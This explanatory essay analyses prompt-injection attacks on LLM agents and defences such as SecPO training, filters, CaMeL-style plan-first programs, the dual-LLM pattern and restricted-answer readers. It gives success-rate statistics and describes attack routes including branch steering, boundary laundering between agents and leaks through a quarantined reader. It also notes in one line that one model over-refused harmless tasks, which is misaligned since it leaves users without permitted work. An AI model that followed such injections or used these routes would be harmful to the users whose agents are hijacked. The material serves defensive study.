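Chen and colleagues think Meta SecAlign is weak because it was trained only on weak attacks and because the reference model in the formula is itself easy to attack.

Suppose that, with an injection present, the original model prefers the bad answer by 9 to 1, and after training the new model prefers the good answer by 9 to 1. That is an 81-fold improvement in the odds, so the formula treats the exercise as largely learned. But the attack still works one time in ten, which is a bad result. SecPO instead compares the new model with the original model's odds on the same exercise *without* the injection. Those might be 10,000 to 1 in favor of the good answer, which leaves the new model far behind. With these invented odds and the β of 0.1 that Chen and colleagues used, SecPO's next correction is about 1.7 times as large as the original formula's. Across training, the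 correction grows most for the exercises in which the injection had swayed the original model most.

To fix the weak attacks, Chen and colleagues had a second language model rewrite each inserted instruction during training. A third model scored the attempts, and after 240 of them the model being trained learned from the most effective one. Training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. They saved the resulting 19,157 exercises and used them to train the larger Qwen model in seven hours on eight processors.

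| Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Meta SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| DTaP-Bench, strong fixed attacks | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

Both changes helped in a separate test on ordinary instruction-following exercises. Stronger training attacks alone cut one adaptive attack's success rate on the Qwen model from 93.7 to 60.9 percent, and adding the new reference cut it to 13.3 percent. Encouragingly, the resistance carried over to agent tasks, although the training exercises contained no agents or tools, and even to instructions written on images. The adaptive AgentDojo figure comes from only 80 tasks, and the attacker succeeded on seven of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17 percent.

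The training target is a version of noninterference. Chen and colleagues define an ideal model as one that gives the same answers to a text with an injection as it would with the injection removed. This is easy to specify during training because the trainers inserted the injection and still have the clean copy, but there is no clean copy of a real inbox. An email saying "please put us down for Friday at 3pm" is an instruction from a stranger that the meeting assistant's user wants carried out. Chen and colleagues say that following instructions in data only when they are consistent with the user's request is an open problem, although their model did keep its ability to change plans in response to harmless content.

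The attacks that still succeeded often presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks, the agent also finished the job it was given, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Filters

A filter is a separate classifier that looks for injections and blocks or removes them. Some filters read the incoming text before the agent does. Others, called probes, read the agent model's internal activity for signs that it is responding to an injection. Developers train both on examples of hostile and harmless content, so both have difficulty recognising attacks unlike those examples.

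Filters also raise many false alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of honest mail. It will flag about 100 honest emails for every attack it catches. A developer can make the filter less sensitive so that it flags fewer honest emails, but then it will miss more attacks.

Filters still help a good deal. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, which VentureBeat reported in mid-2026, an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded on 7.03 percent of single attempts without the company's additional safeguards and on 2.09 percent with them, a reduction of about 70 percent. Safeguards help less when the attacker can keep trying. In a February 2026 test of Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, which VentureBeat also covered, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6 percent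 without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

### Success rates against deployed models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, though it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Opus 5, released in July, was already highly resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on it in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan had a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate is probably below about 2.3 percent. The main reported rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent was 31 percent before safeguards, but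 the Opus 5 result comes from Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may account for part of the drop.

Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99 percent of direct attacks in OpenAI's October tests but only 97.13 percent of those arriving in outside content, a failure rate nearly 300 times higher. The previous model failed on about 0.05 percent of automatically generated direct attacks and more often when attacks came through tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). One likely reason is that an agent can refuse a suspicious request from a user, but it has to go on using the web page it was told to read. The direct and indirect attacks also differ in content, so the ratio doesn't measure only the effect of how the attack arrives.

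These numbers are hard to compare across companies, or even across one company's products. Attacks on Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8 percent of first attempts succeeded when the same model was operating a computer screen.

### How a small rate grows

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from Gray Swan that can be used to check this formula against a late-2025 model. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 38 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and near certainty in a hundred.

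| Attempts | Measured | Formula with *p* = 4.7% | 37% of targets immune, *p* = 7.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate climbs steeply, but much less than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that an attacker who has failed 50 times is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on the first. In practice some tasks are probably much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones. The last column shows an invented example in which attacks never succeed on 37 percent of tasks and each attempt on the others has a 7.5 percent chance of success. The example matches the measurements almost exactly, but three measurements are too few to show that it is the right explanation. A more gradual spread of difficulty might fit just as well,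 and then the rate would keep rising after the hundredth attempt.

This uncertainty matters for the newer models. A 2 percent success rate after 15 attempts could mean that each attempt has a 0.13 percent chance of succeeding against any target, in which case 500 attempts would succeed against about half of the targets. It could also mean that 2 percent of targets are easy to attack and the rest are immune, in which case the rate would still be 2 percent after 500 attempts.

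Attempts can also depend on each other, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. Tests usually provide that feedback, and Chen and colleagues also let their attacker see the user's task and the surrounding data. A stranger emailing someone else's assistant normally sees neither, and may never find out whether an attempt failed, but can practise on a private copy of the same product first.

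### Whether a low rate is enough

One response to these results is that the argument no longer holds in practice. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, wrote that with a well-trained model, probes and Claude Code's auto mode together, the attack success rate "drops to ~0". Chen and colleagues think their results weaken the common view that "you cannot rely on a model to be secure". People already rely on locks, banks and human assistants that sometimes fail. If nearly everyone who tries to redirect an agent fails, it is odd to say that whoever writes the content controls the agent.

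The opposing view is that a success rate describes only the attacks that somebody tried. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The models have improved a great deal since then, but a test still cannot establish the kind of security he meant, because an agent is steerable if any content would steer it. There are about 10⁹⁸⁹ possible messages of 500 characters, and a test with 800 attempts samples almost none of them. A better search raised the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2.2 percent to 78.8 percent. Chen and colleagues also say the problem is unsolved. They expect that stronger attacks may defeat their model, and they found that Opus 5 refused harmless tasks often enough to make it less useful.

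Repeated attempts can be spread across many targets. If a message works on one assistant in 10,000, sending it to ten million assistants will succeed about 1,000 times on average. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but if all the assistants use the same model, the actual number may be close to zero or far above 1,000. Attacks are also cheap. SecPO raised the average cost of a successful AgentDojo attack from $5.92 to $34.90, which might deter someone trying to add spam to a calendar but not someone after a $50,000 payment.

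The falling rates should reassure a user more when less is at stake. If each attempt has a 0.13 percent chance of succeeding, an attack that would cost the user $100 has an expected cost of about 13 cents per attempt, and a useful assistant is easily worth that. For the $50,000 invoice, the expected cost is about $65 per attempt, and the attacker chooses how many attempts to make. Relying on the model's training alone seems reasonable in the first case but unwise in the second.

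Better separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to switch from commands to misleading information, such as a false bug report that contains no instructions but leads a coding agent to conclude that it needs to download a particular package.

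## Fixing the actions before the content is read

Even a well-trained model chooses its next action after reading the attacker's text. The simplest way to avoid this is to have the model choose its tool calls from the user's request alone, before reading any untrusted content. Software then carries out those calls regardless of the content. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep working across many requests, calls such defences plan-first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe three versions, which differ in how much the content can affect.

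### Action selectors

An action selector uses the model only to translate the user's request into one or more actions from a list that developers wrote in advance. The model never sees the results of those actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer service chatbot that can only fetch a link to the customer's last order, direct the customer to the password settings page, or direct the customer to the payment settings page. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with a blank that the model fills in.

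The untrusted content never reaches the model, so it can't influence which action the model picks. This is noninterference, and as usual it limits what the agent can do. Willison points out that such an agent can't read an email. A file-search assistant would need a ready-made command for every kind of search, so its user couldn't just ask for anything that looks tax-related. Developers can make the chatbot stricter still by having it refuse any request that doesn't closely resemble one on an approved list, but it will then refuse reasonable requests that nobody anticipated.

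### Lists of calls

In the plan-then-execute version, the model writes a list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted content. The model can then read the results of those calls and use them to fill in missing details, but it can't change the list.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss, John Doe. The plan consists of one call that reads today's calendar and another that sends an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body left blank.

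Suppose the user's calendar contains a meeting invitation from a stranger, with an injection in its description. The model reads the injection while drafting the email and tries to follow it. If the injection is an instruction to send the whole mailbox to an outside address, the mailbox isn't sent, because the plan contains no such call. The attacker also can't redirect the email meant for John Doe, because his address was already in the plan when the software opened the calendar.

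The attacker can still write every word of the body, and the boss is likely to trust the message because it comes from the user's own account. The message could leave out a real meeting, invent a false one or ask him to approve something. It could also contain a new injection aimed at the boss's assistant.

In the notation used earlier, *a*(*c*) is what the agent does when the content is *c*. It helps to split this into two parts:

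*a*(*c*) = (*t*, *x*(*c*)).

Here *t* is the part the plan fixes, which is the tools, their order and some of their arguments, and *x*(*c*) is whatever the model fills in later. The attacker has zero bits of influence over *t* and so cannot fully control any agent that has tools outside the plan. But *x*(*c*) can carry thousands of bits if it includes the body of an email.

The protection this gives depends on which arguments the plan fixes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if the file assistant commits only to a command that finds files and a command that moves them, an injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

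In a worse case, a user asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants, drawing on recent messages. The natural plan is to read the email, search the mailbox and send a reply. If the sender is an attacker, this plan sends them the reply and lets their email determine what the assistant searches for. The plan contains the whole lethal trifecta, so the attacker doesn't need to add a tool call.

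### Programs written in advance

The third version replaces the list with a short program. For the schedule task, it might look like this:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
text = ask_model("Turn this into a short message", schedule)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=text)
```

An injection in the calendar can still rewrite the message, but the program also specifies where each argument comes from. The model that drafts the text receives only today's calendar, so no injection can make it include last month's emails. By contrast, a model that fills in the arguments in a list of actions could draw on anything in its conversation.

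Programs can also contain loops and branches. If a user wants to tell regular collaborators about a vacation, a program can loop over the addresses it finds, so the number of emails doesn't have to be known in advance. But those addresses now come from the mailbox, and a stranger who writes often enough might count as a collaborator.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. To extract something from a text, the program calls a separate quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores that model's answer in a variable and never shows it to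 the planning model.

One of their sample programs tells Bob about a meeting. It reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. Here the text is fixed and the recipient comes from untrusted content, the reverse of the schedule task. Anyone who can post a false address for Bob in the channel can receive the message, which would be serious if it were a contract rather than a meeting time.

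In such cases, CaMeL's interpreter also tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and before each tool call it runs a policy that can refuse the call based on those tags. A policy could, for example, block messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. This protection comes from the tags and policies, not from writing the program in advance.

### What a fixed program guarantees

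These designs aim for a property that security researchers call control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as having this property if it stays within a program determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted content may affect which of the program's branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one.

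*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with data-flow security, which requires that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of the calls or the values that determine which branch runs. Writing the program in advance does not provide data-flow security. A planner can decide where a value should go without knowing what the value is, just as a company can decide that invoices go to the accounts department before any arrive. But a person or model has to read an invoice to judge whether it is genuine, and that reader can be fooled.

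Branches have the same weakness. Foerster and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, using plans with many branches for what might appear there. They describe an attack called branch steering, in which misleading content makes the quarantined model return false information, so that the program takes a branch the attacker prefers. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent followed the plan's routine for dismissing cookie notices and ended up on the attacker's site, a result the user would have rejected even though every step was in the plan.

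The guarantee also requires that the planner read only trusted text, but planners usually read descriptions of the installed tools, and an attacker may have written one of them. *SPA* describes a system called ACE that deals with this by planning with imaginary tools, which it derives from the user's request alone. A separate step then matches them to real tools. The agent cannot proceed if no installed tool matches or if the request is too vague to show what tool it needs.

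Agents that delegate work to other agents create a similar problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without any policies on its tool calls. A user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, where the researchers had planted an injection. A coordinating agent had the records summarised, then put the summary in an instruction telling a third agent to send it to Julie. The third agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so its planning model read the injection and added a call that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The attack did not change the first two agents' programs.

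The researchers call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treats as untrusted becomes a trusted instruction for the next. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL protection. None succeeded when the agents also passed instructions and data to each other separately. The 0.2 percent rate shouldn't be too reassuring, because the gap exists and the rate measures only how often a particular set of attacks got through it.

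Writing the program first also lets software or a person check it before anything happens. An ordinary agent decides each step as it goes, so it has no complete plan to check. Nikolaou and colleagues convert CaMeL's programs into simplified models that a standard verification tool can search exhaustively. The tool can confirm, for example, that no path through the program disconnects a computer from the network without first getting approval. If it finds a path that does, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program. The method has to allow for loops stopping after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

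### Tasks that one sequence can complete

Whether an agent can fix its actions in advance depends on the task. In the test from Costa and colleagues described earlier, *S*(*d*) is the set of correct action sequences when the data is in state *d*. If *D* is the set of states that the data might be in, a task is data-independent when

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taking the intersection over every *d* in *D*.

One sequence of actions must be correct for every state. The meeting task has no such sequence, because whether it requires an event depends on the mailbox.

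The result of the test depends on what the tools can do. A fixed sequence can forward three emails only if a call can refer to an earlier result by name, as in "send whatever the first call returned". Otherwise the sequence would have to contain the emails' text, which differs between mailboxes. A fixed sequence can send a summary of the emails only if one of the tools is a model that can write one. Costa and colleagues therefore separate the data-independent tasks that need a model to process text from those that don't.

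They used these categories to classify the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo by hand. The percentages they report correspond to about the following numbers.

| AgentDojo setting | Tasks | Fixed sequence is enough | Fixed sequence plus a model to process text | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 19 | 19 | 2 |
| Travel | 20 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Banking | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Slack | 21 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
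| Total | 97 | 26 | 51 | 20 |

In nearly four-fifths of the tasks, the agent can choose its tool calls before seeing any content. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant should rarely need untrusted data to choose its actions. That looks about right for the office tasks, of which only 5 percent are data-dependent. It fits the banking and Slack tasks much less well, since 43 percent of them are data-dependent. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

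These counts involve some judgment. A benchmark supplies one prepared state of the data, and if *D* contained only that state, every solvable task would be data-independent, because a sequence that worked once would always work. Whoever classifies the tasks therefore has to imagine what else the mailbox or bank account might have contained. For example, paying a bill takes the same calls every time if every bill in *D* is genuine and unpaid. If *D* also includes bills the user has already paid, the right sequence sometimes stops before the payment, so the task is data-dependent.

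### Tasks that one program can complete

Failing Costa and colleagues' test doesn't mean an agent has to plan as it reads. A program written in advance can handle the meeting task with a single branch. It reads the emails, uses a quarantined model to check whether they contain a meeting request, and creates an event only if the model finds one.

A program π makes the sequence of calls π(*d*) when the data is in state *d*. It completes the task if π(*d*) is in *S*(*d*) for every *d*. Data independence is the special case in which π(*d*) is the same for every *d*. For the meeting task, π(*d*) has two possible values, and the user named both in the request.

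Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, seem to use a test closer to this broader one. They count only 6 of the same 97 AgentDojo tasks as needing dynamic planning, while Costa and colleagues count 20 as data-dependent. They ask whether an agent can predict the whole series of actions from the request, before making any calls. Their example of a predictable task is paying a bill stored in a named file, which takes one call to read the file and one to send the money. Costa and colleagues' test gives the same answer here if a model can extract the amount and the payee.

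The two tests can classify a task differently when the request contains a condition. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the assistant to look up a hotel's reviews and book a room if its rating is above 4. No single sequence of actions is right for every rating, so the task is data-dependent by Costa and colleagues' definition. But the agent can foresee both outcomes and never has to revise its plan. If Li and colleagues count such tasks as predictable, that probably explains much of the difference between 20 and 6. Foerster and colleagues use "data-dependent" more narrowly than Costa and colleagues, for tasks in which the untrusted data itself specifies the actions to take.

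| Request | Can one sequence do it? | Can one program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the last three emails | Yes | Yes |
| Send a summary of them | Yes, if a model is one of the tools | Yes |
| Book the hotel if its rating is above 4 | No | Yes, with a branch |
| Complete the tasks on today's to-do list | No | Only if the planner foresees every kind of task |

Branches also give the content more influence. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo average 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, and that about 79 percent of the branches depend only on values internal to the plan. The researchers' own programs for operating a computer through its screen average about 41 calls and 40 branches. Forty yes-or-no branches in a row allow up to about a trillion paths, although nested branches allow far fewer. An attacker who can mislead the quarantined model may have many paths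 to choose from, but every path consists of calls the planner wrote.

Whether a program can do the job also depends on what the planner knows. In Li and colleagues' own benchmark, a bank may interrupt a payment of more than $500 to ask for a one-time code, which it has sent to the user's inbox. A planner that knows this rule can include a branch that fetches the code, but without that branch the program stops when the bank asks for it. Fixed plans do so badly on this benchmark because every task includes some step that the user's request doesn't reveal.

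Planning ahead also requires knowing what each tool will do. Chow and colleagues point out that earlier plan-first systems worked only with small, well-defined sets of actions whose side effects were known in advance. Sending an email always does the same thing, but a click at a given point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is there at the time. A planner that commits to the click without seeing the screen can't predict its effect.

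More knowledge helps much less with the to-do list. The planner could prepare branches for common items, such as paying a bill or booking a table, and skip everything else. An agent that completed every item would have to take its actions from the list, so anyone who could add an item could choose what the agent does.

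## Letting one model read and another act

An agent that fixes its actions in advance has to foresee every step the content might call for. An agent could instead choose actions as results arrive, as long as the model choosing them never reads text an attacker may have written and a second model does the reading. Willison (2023) proposed this design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before CaMeL, which builds on it.

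### Willison's three components

The planning model takes the user's requests and has access to the tools. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger could have written. It has no tools, and Willison tells designers to expect that it could "go rogue at any moment". The controller is ordinary software that interacts with the user, runs the tools and passes values between the two models.

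Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The controller passes this request to the planning model, which outputs a call to fetch one email and store it as VAR1. Once the controller has done this, the planning model outputs a request to summarize VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the email's text, sends the completed request to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. It sends the planning model only a notice that the summary is ready. The planning model then outputs an instruction to show the user a short heading followed by VAR2.

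The planning model sees only the user's request, two names and a notice that the summary is ready. An injection in the email can take over the quarantined model and spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent send or delete anything because it never reaches the model that requests those actions.

Foerster and colleagues describe a later version of the design in which the planning model, unlike CaMeL's, writes one line per turn and stores each result for later use. Writing line by line helps only if the planning model receives new information between lines, and in the summary example it receives none about what the email says.

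Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planning model undoes the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a paper on information flow in agents, also says that systems with the split permanently built into their architecture are too rigid.

### Values the planning model cannot open

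Passing values by name is enough for any task in which the planning model needs to know where a value should go but not what it is. Costa and colleagues tested a planner that passes every tool result this way, using GPT-4o on AgentDojo. A standard attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against this planner. It succeeded 21 times against a version that could also open the stored values, because no rule stopped the planning model from using its tools after reading an untrusted value.

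The result of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's scoring recorded 12 successful attacks against the planner that only passed names. Costa and colleagues reviewed such cases by hand and discounted all 12. One of their grounds was that an attack had changed some text without changing the agent's course of action or leaking anything confidential. That is a reasonable way to count hijackings, but the changed text may still harm a user who relies on it.

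Values that the planning model never receives can also change what the agent does. Willison (2025) reports in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that Google DeepMind's researchers found this flaw in his design. In their example, the quarantined model reads meeting notes to find Bob's address and the name of the document he wants. As with the false address in the chat channel, anyone who can write in the notes can redirect the message, and presumably choose which document it carries. CaMeL's tags and policies are meant to catch this.

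The quarantined model can also leak information, even without tools. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives the example of a plan that reads the user's private notes and a stranger's email, asks the quarantined model to draft a reply using both, and sends the result. An uncompromised model would base its reply only on the email, but a hijacked one can quote the notes, and the plan will send them. It is therefore safer to give the quarantined model only the text its question is about.

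A value can do harm even if it is only shown to the user. Willison points out that a summary might persuade the user to copy private data into an attacker's website, which would get around every restriction on the agent's tools.

### Answers from a fixed list

The meeting assistant can't work with names alone, because it has to know whether there is a meeting request before deciding whether to create an event. Willison's 2023 proposal allowed an exception for such cases. If the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, ordinary software can check that its answer is one of them before passing it to the planning model.

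Costa and colleagues turn this exception into a tool. The planning model supplies a question, the names of the values to consult and the permitted form of the answer. The software then restricts the quarantined model, token by token, to answers of that form. With this tool, the meeting task takes five calls:

1. Read the last three emails and store them under a name.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, with true and false as the only possible answers, and store the answer.
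3. Open that answer.
4. If it is true, ask the quarantined model to extract the event's details in the format the calendar expects, and store them.
5. Create the event from the stored details without opening them.

If the answer is false, the agent stops after the third call. Either way, the planning model learns one bit about the emails. Costa and colleagues' strictest rule lets a tool call depend only on trusted inputs, so it would forbid the fifth call, because a stranger's email determined whether that call happened. They accept a weaker rule here because they consider an answer of only true or false unlikely to carry an injection.

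The sender of an email can still get a "true", choose the event's day and hour, and name the guests. This influence is much greater than the one bit that the planning model receives, because the event's details go directly from the quarantined model to the calendar. By the earlier count, those details carry about 20 bits even without a free-text description. If the calendar emails invitations automatically, the sender also chooses who receives messages from the user.

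The fourth call has another weakness because it gives the quarantined model all three emails at once. A hostile email could make the model copy text from the other two into the event's description and list the hostile email's author as a guest.

Costa and colleagues suggest that the fixed list could also contain actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. This lets an agent handle some requests it learns about only from its inbox, including parts of a to-do list. But anyone who can write to the inbox can try to trigger any action on the list, so the safety of the design depends on which actions the designer includes.

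Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested restricted answers on three tasks that need them. Their quarantined model can pass the planning model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and items from a fixed list, but no free text.

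One of their agents arranges a meeting with another person by email. The quarantined model reads the conversation and returns a list of one-hour slots the other person has suggested, along with a meeting description that the planning model can't open. The planning model compares the slots with the user's calendar and either proposes new times or books the meeting. Another model, which hasn't seen the conversation, writes the emails.

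| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, restricted answers | Attacks succeeding, ordinary design | Attacks succeeding, restricted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Software bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In the calendar test, an attack succeeded if the agent's emails revealed private details from the user's calendar. The zeros are expected from the design, because the injected text never reached the planning model. They don't measure resistance to false information, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their definition of an attack. For example, a correspondent who falsely claims to be free only on Friday evening can still get a meeting then.

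Restricting the answers did not reduce the calendar agent's performance, because a proposed time can easily be chosen from a list. Bug reports are harder to reduce to a set of allowed answers. The quarantined model could pass on a category of bug, the files involved and some line numbers, but not the reporter's explanation of what went wrong, and the bug-fixing agent made about a third fewer successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable testing to find a workable set of answers for this task.

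Whole numbers need a limit too, because a long enough number can in principle encode any text, although a model would have to decode the number before it could follow any instruction in it. For a similar reason, Jacob and colleagues limit the length of the lists that the quarantined model may return.

### Reading each document separately

When a task involves many documents, a hostile one can affect how the quarantined model reads the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose preventing this with a version of map-reduce, a standard method for processing large datasets. A separate copy of the model reads each document (the "map" step), and another program or model then combines the answers (the "reduce" step).

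In one example, a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. One copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. The agent collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends the email. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could have done the same with an ordinary invoice.

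Suppose one of 100 files is hostile. If a single model reads them all and returns 100 yes-or-no answers, the hostile file might determine every answer, including whether the genuine invoices get through. With a separate reader for each file, it determines only its own answer. In general, an attacker who writes *k* of the files controls at most *k* bits, however many files there are.

This protection also depends on the second step. If the model that writes the email reads the selected files in full, any injection in them reaches a model that can send mail. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. The second step can use a model if software first checks that each answer has a safe form, such as a number. Alternatively, the second step can be ordinary software that performs a calculation in which a few false answers make little difference.

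Jacob and colleagues' shopping agent combines these ideas. Its quarantined model reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for the review's support for the product and one for its relevance. The agent takes the median of each set of scores. Suppose four honest reviews get support scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9, and an attacker writes a fifth. The median stays at 8 whatever the fifth score is, whereas the average could range from 6.4 to 8.4. However, an attacker who writes three of the five reviews can set the median to any score.

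Separate reading doesn't suit every task. If one email proposes a meeting on Friday and the next moves it to Monday, an assistant that reads each email alone may book both days. To handle the change correctly, the assistant must let one email affect how it treats another, which separate reading is meant to prevent.

### A three-word menu

Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe a much narrower reader in *L3M*. It is one of several arrangements that developers can build with L3M, Amazon's software for running agents. In their example, an agent sorts bug reports that anyone on the internet can write. The agent never opens a report itself. It calls a small program, which fetches the page and starts a fresh model with no access to the project's files or the network. The program asks this model a single question, such as whether the page reports a regression (a newly introduced fault)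 in the parser.

The program turns the model's reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". Any other reply, a failure or a timeout also becomes "unclear". Only that word reaches the agent, and the program discards the model that read the page. Each call therefore gives the page at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of influence over the agent, though repeated questions raise the total.

The bound holds only if the designer fixes the three words before anyone reads the page and the agent learns nothing from the call except the word. Timing could break the second condition. If the agent could tell a quick answer from a slow one, there would be six possible outcomes instead of three, or about 2.6 bits. This could happen in L3M, which gives every agent access to a clock, but a program that always waited the same length of time before answering would prevent it.

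The agent also must not read the page any other way. Eisenach and colleagues note that an agent that fetches the page itself will still see the injected instruction, and L3M does not require developers to use the reader.

The model that reads untrusted content must have no private data if an attacker can see the agent's later actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a plan that gives this quarantined model both private notes and an attacker's email, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the model's answer. Neither message contains any of the notes, but a hijacked model can choose its answer to reveal one fact about them. L3M avoids this because its quarantined model receives none of the agent's data.

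The narrow menu limits the agent's useful work as well as the attacker's options. The sorting agent can put a report in the right queue, but it can't tell a developer which input crashes the parser. The meeting assistant couldn't do its job with the three words alone, because none of them specifies a time or a guest.

### Chrome's checking model

Google uses a related design in Chrome, but there the planning model itself reads web pages to choose the browser agent's next action. Parker (2025), who works on Chrome's security team, writes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that this makes the model "inherently vulnerable" to injections. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action before the browser carries it out. Parker says that Willison's design and CaMeL partly inspired the critic.

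The critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. It receives metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content, and it can only approve or reject. When it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which can then revise its plan. If the rejections continue, the planning model can hand control back to the user. A variant of the critic also checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent goes there.

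An injection can therefore reach the model that chooses actions, and the critic is supposed to catch the result. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt. If a page leads the agent to propose a bank transfer, the critic can reject the transfer without seeing the page. If a seller's page leads the agent to choose a counterfeit shirt, the critic is probably less able to stop the purchase, because the user asked for a shirt and the metadata may look normal.

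The critic isn't completely cut off from the attacker either. Parker says web content can't poison it "directly", but the critic sees actions proposed by the planning model, which an attacker may have influenced. The critic is also a model, so its verdict doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that withholding the tools does. Chrome therefore treats the critic as one layer among several and also tries to get the user's permission before purchases, payments and messages.

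Google still uses the critic. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a Google post from August 2026, describes it as an isolated model that examines only an action's metadata. Neither post reports how often the critic stops an attack or how often it rejects an action the user wanted.

### The form of an answer and its truth

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) found that a closed list of options does not by itself stop steering, although attacks on the decision model they tested succeeded less than 4 percent of the time.

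Software can guarantee that the planning model receives only an answer from the list of permitted answers, whatever the content, but it can't guarantee that the answer is correct. An injection in an advertisement may make the quarantined model report a meeting request that isn't there, or an injection in one email may make it overlook a real request in another. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

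Training the quarantined model to resist injections can reduce this kind of error. Foerster and colleagues try to reduce it by adding redundancy to the model's work. Redundancy should help when the errors are independent, but less when the same text fools every reader.

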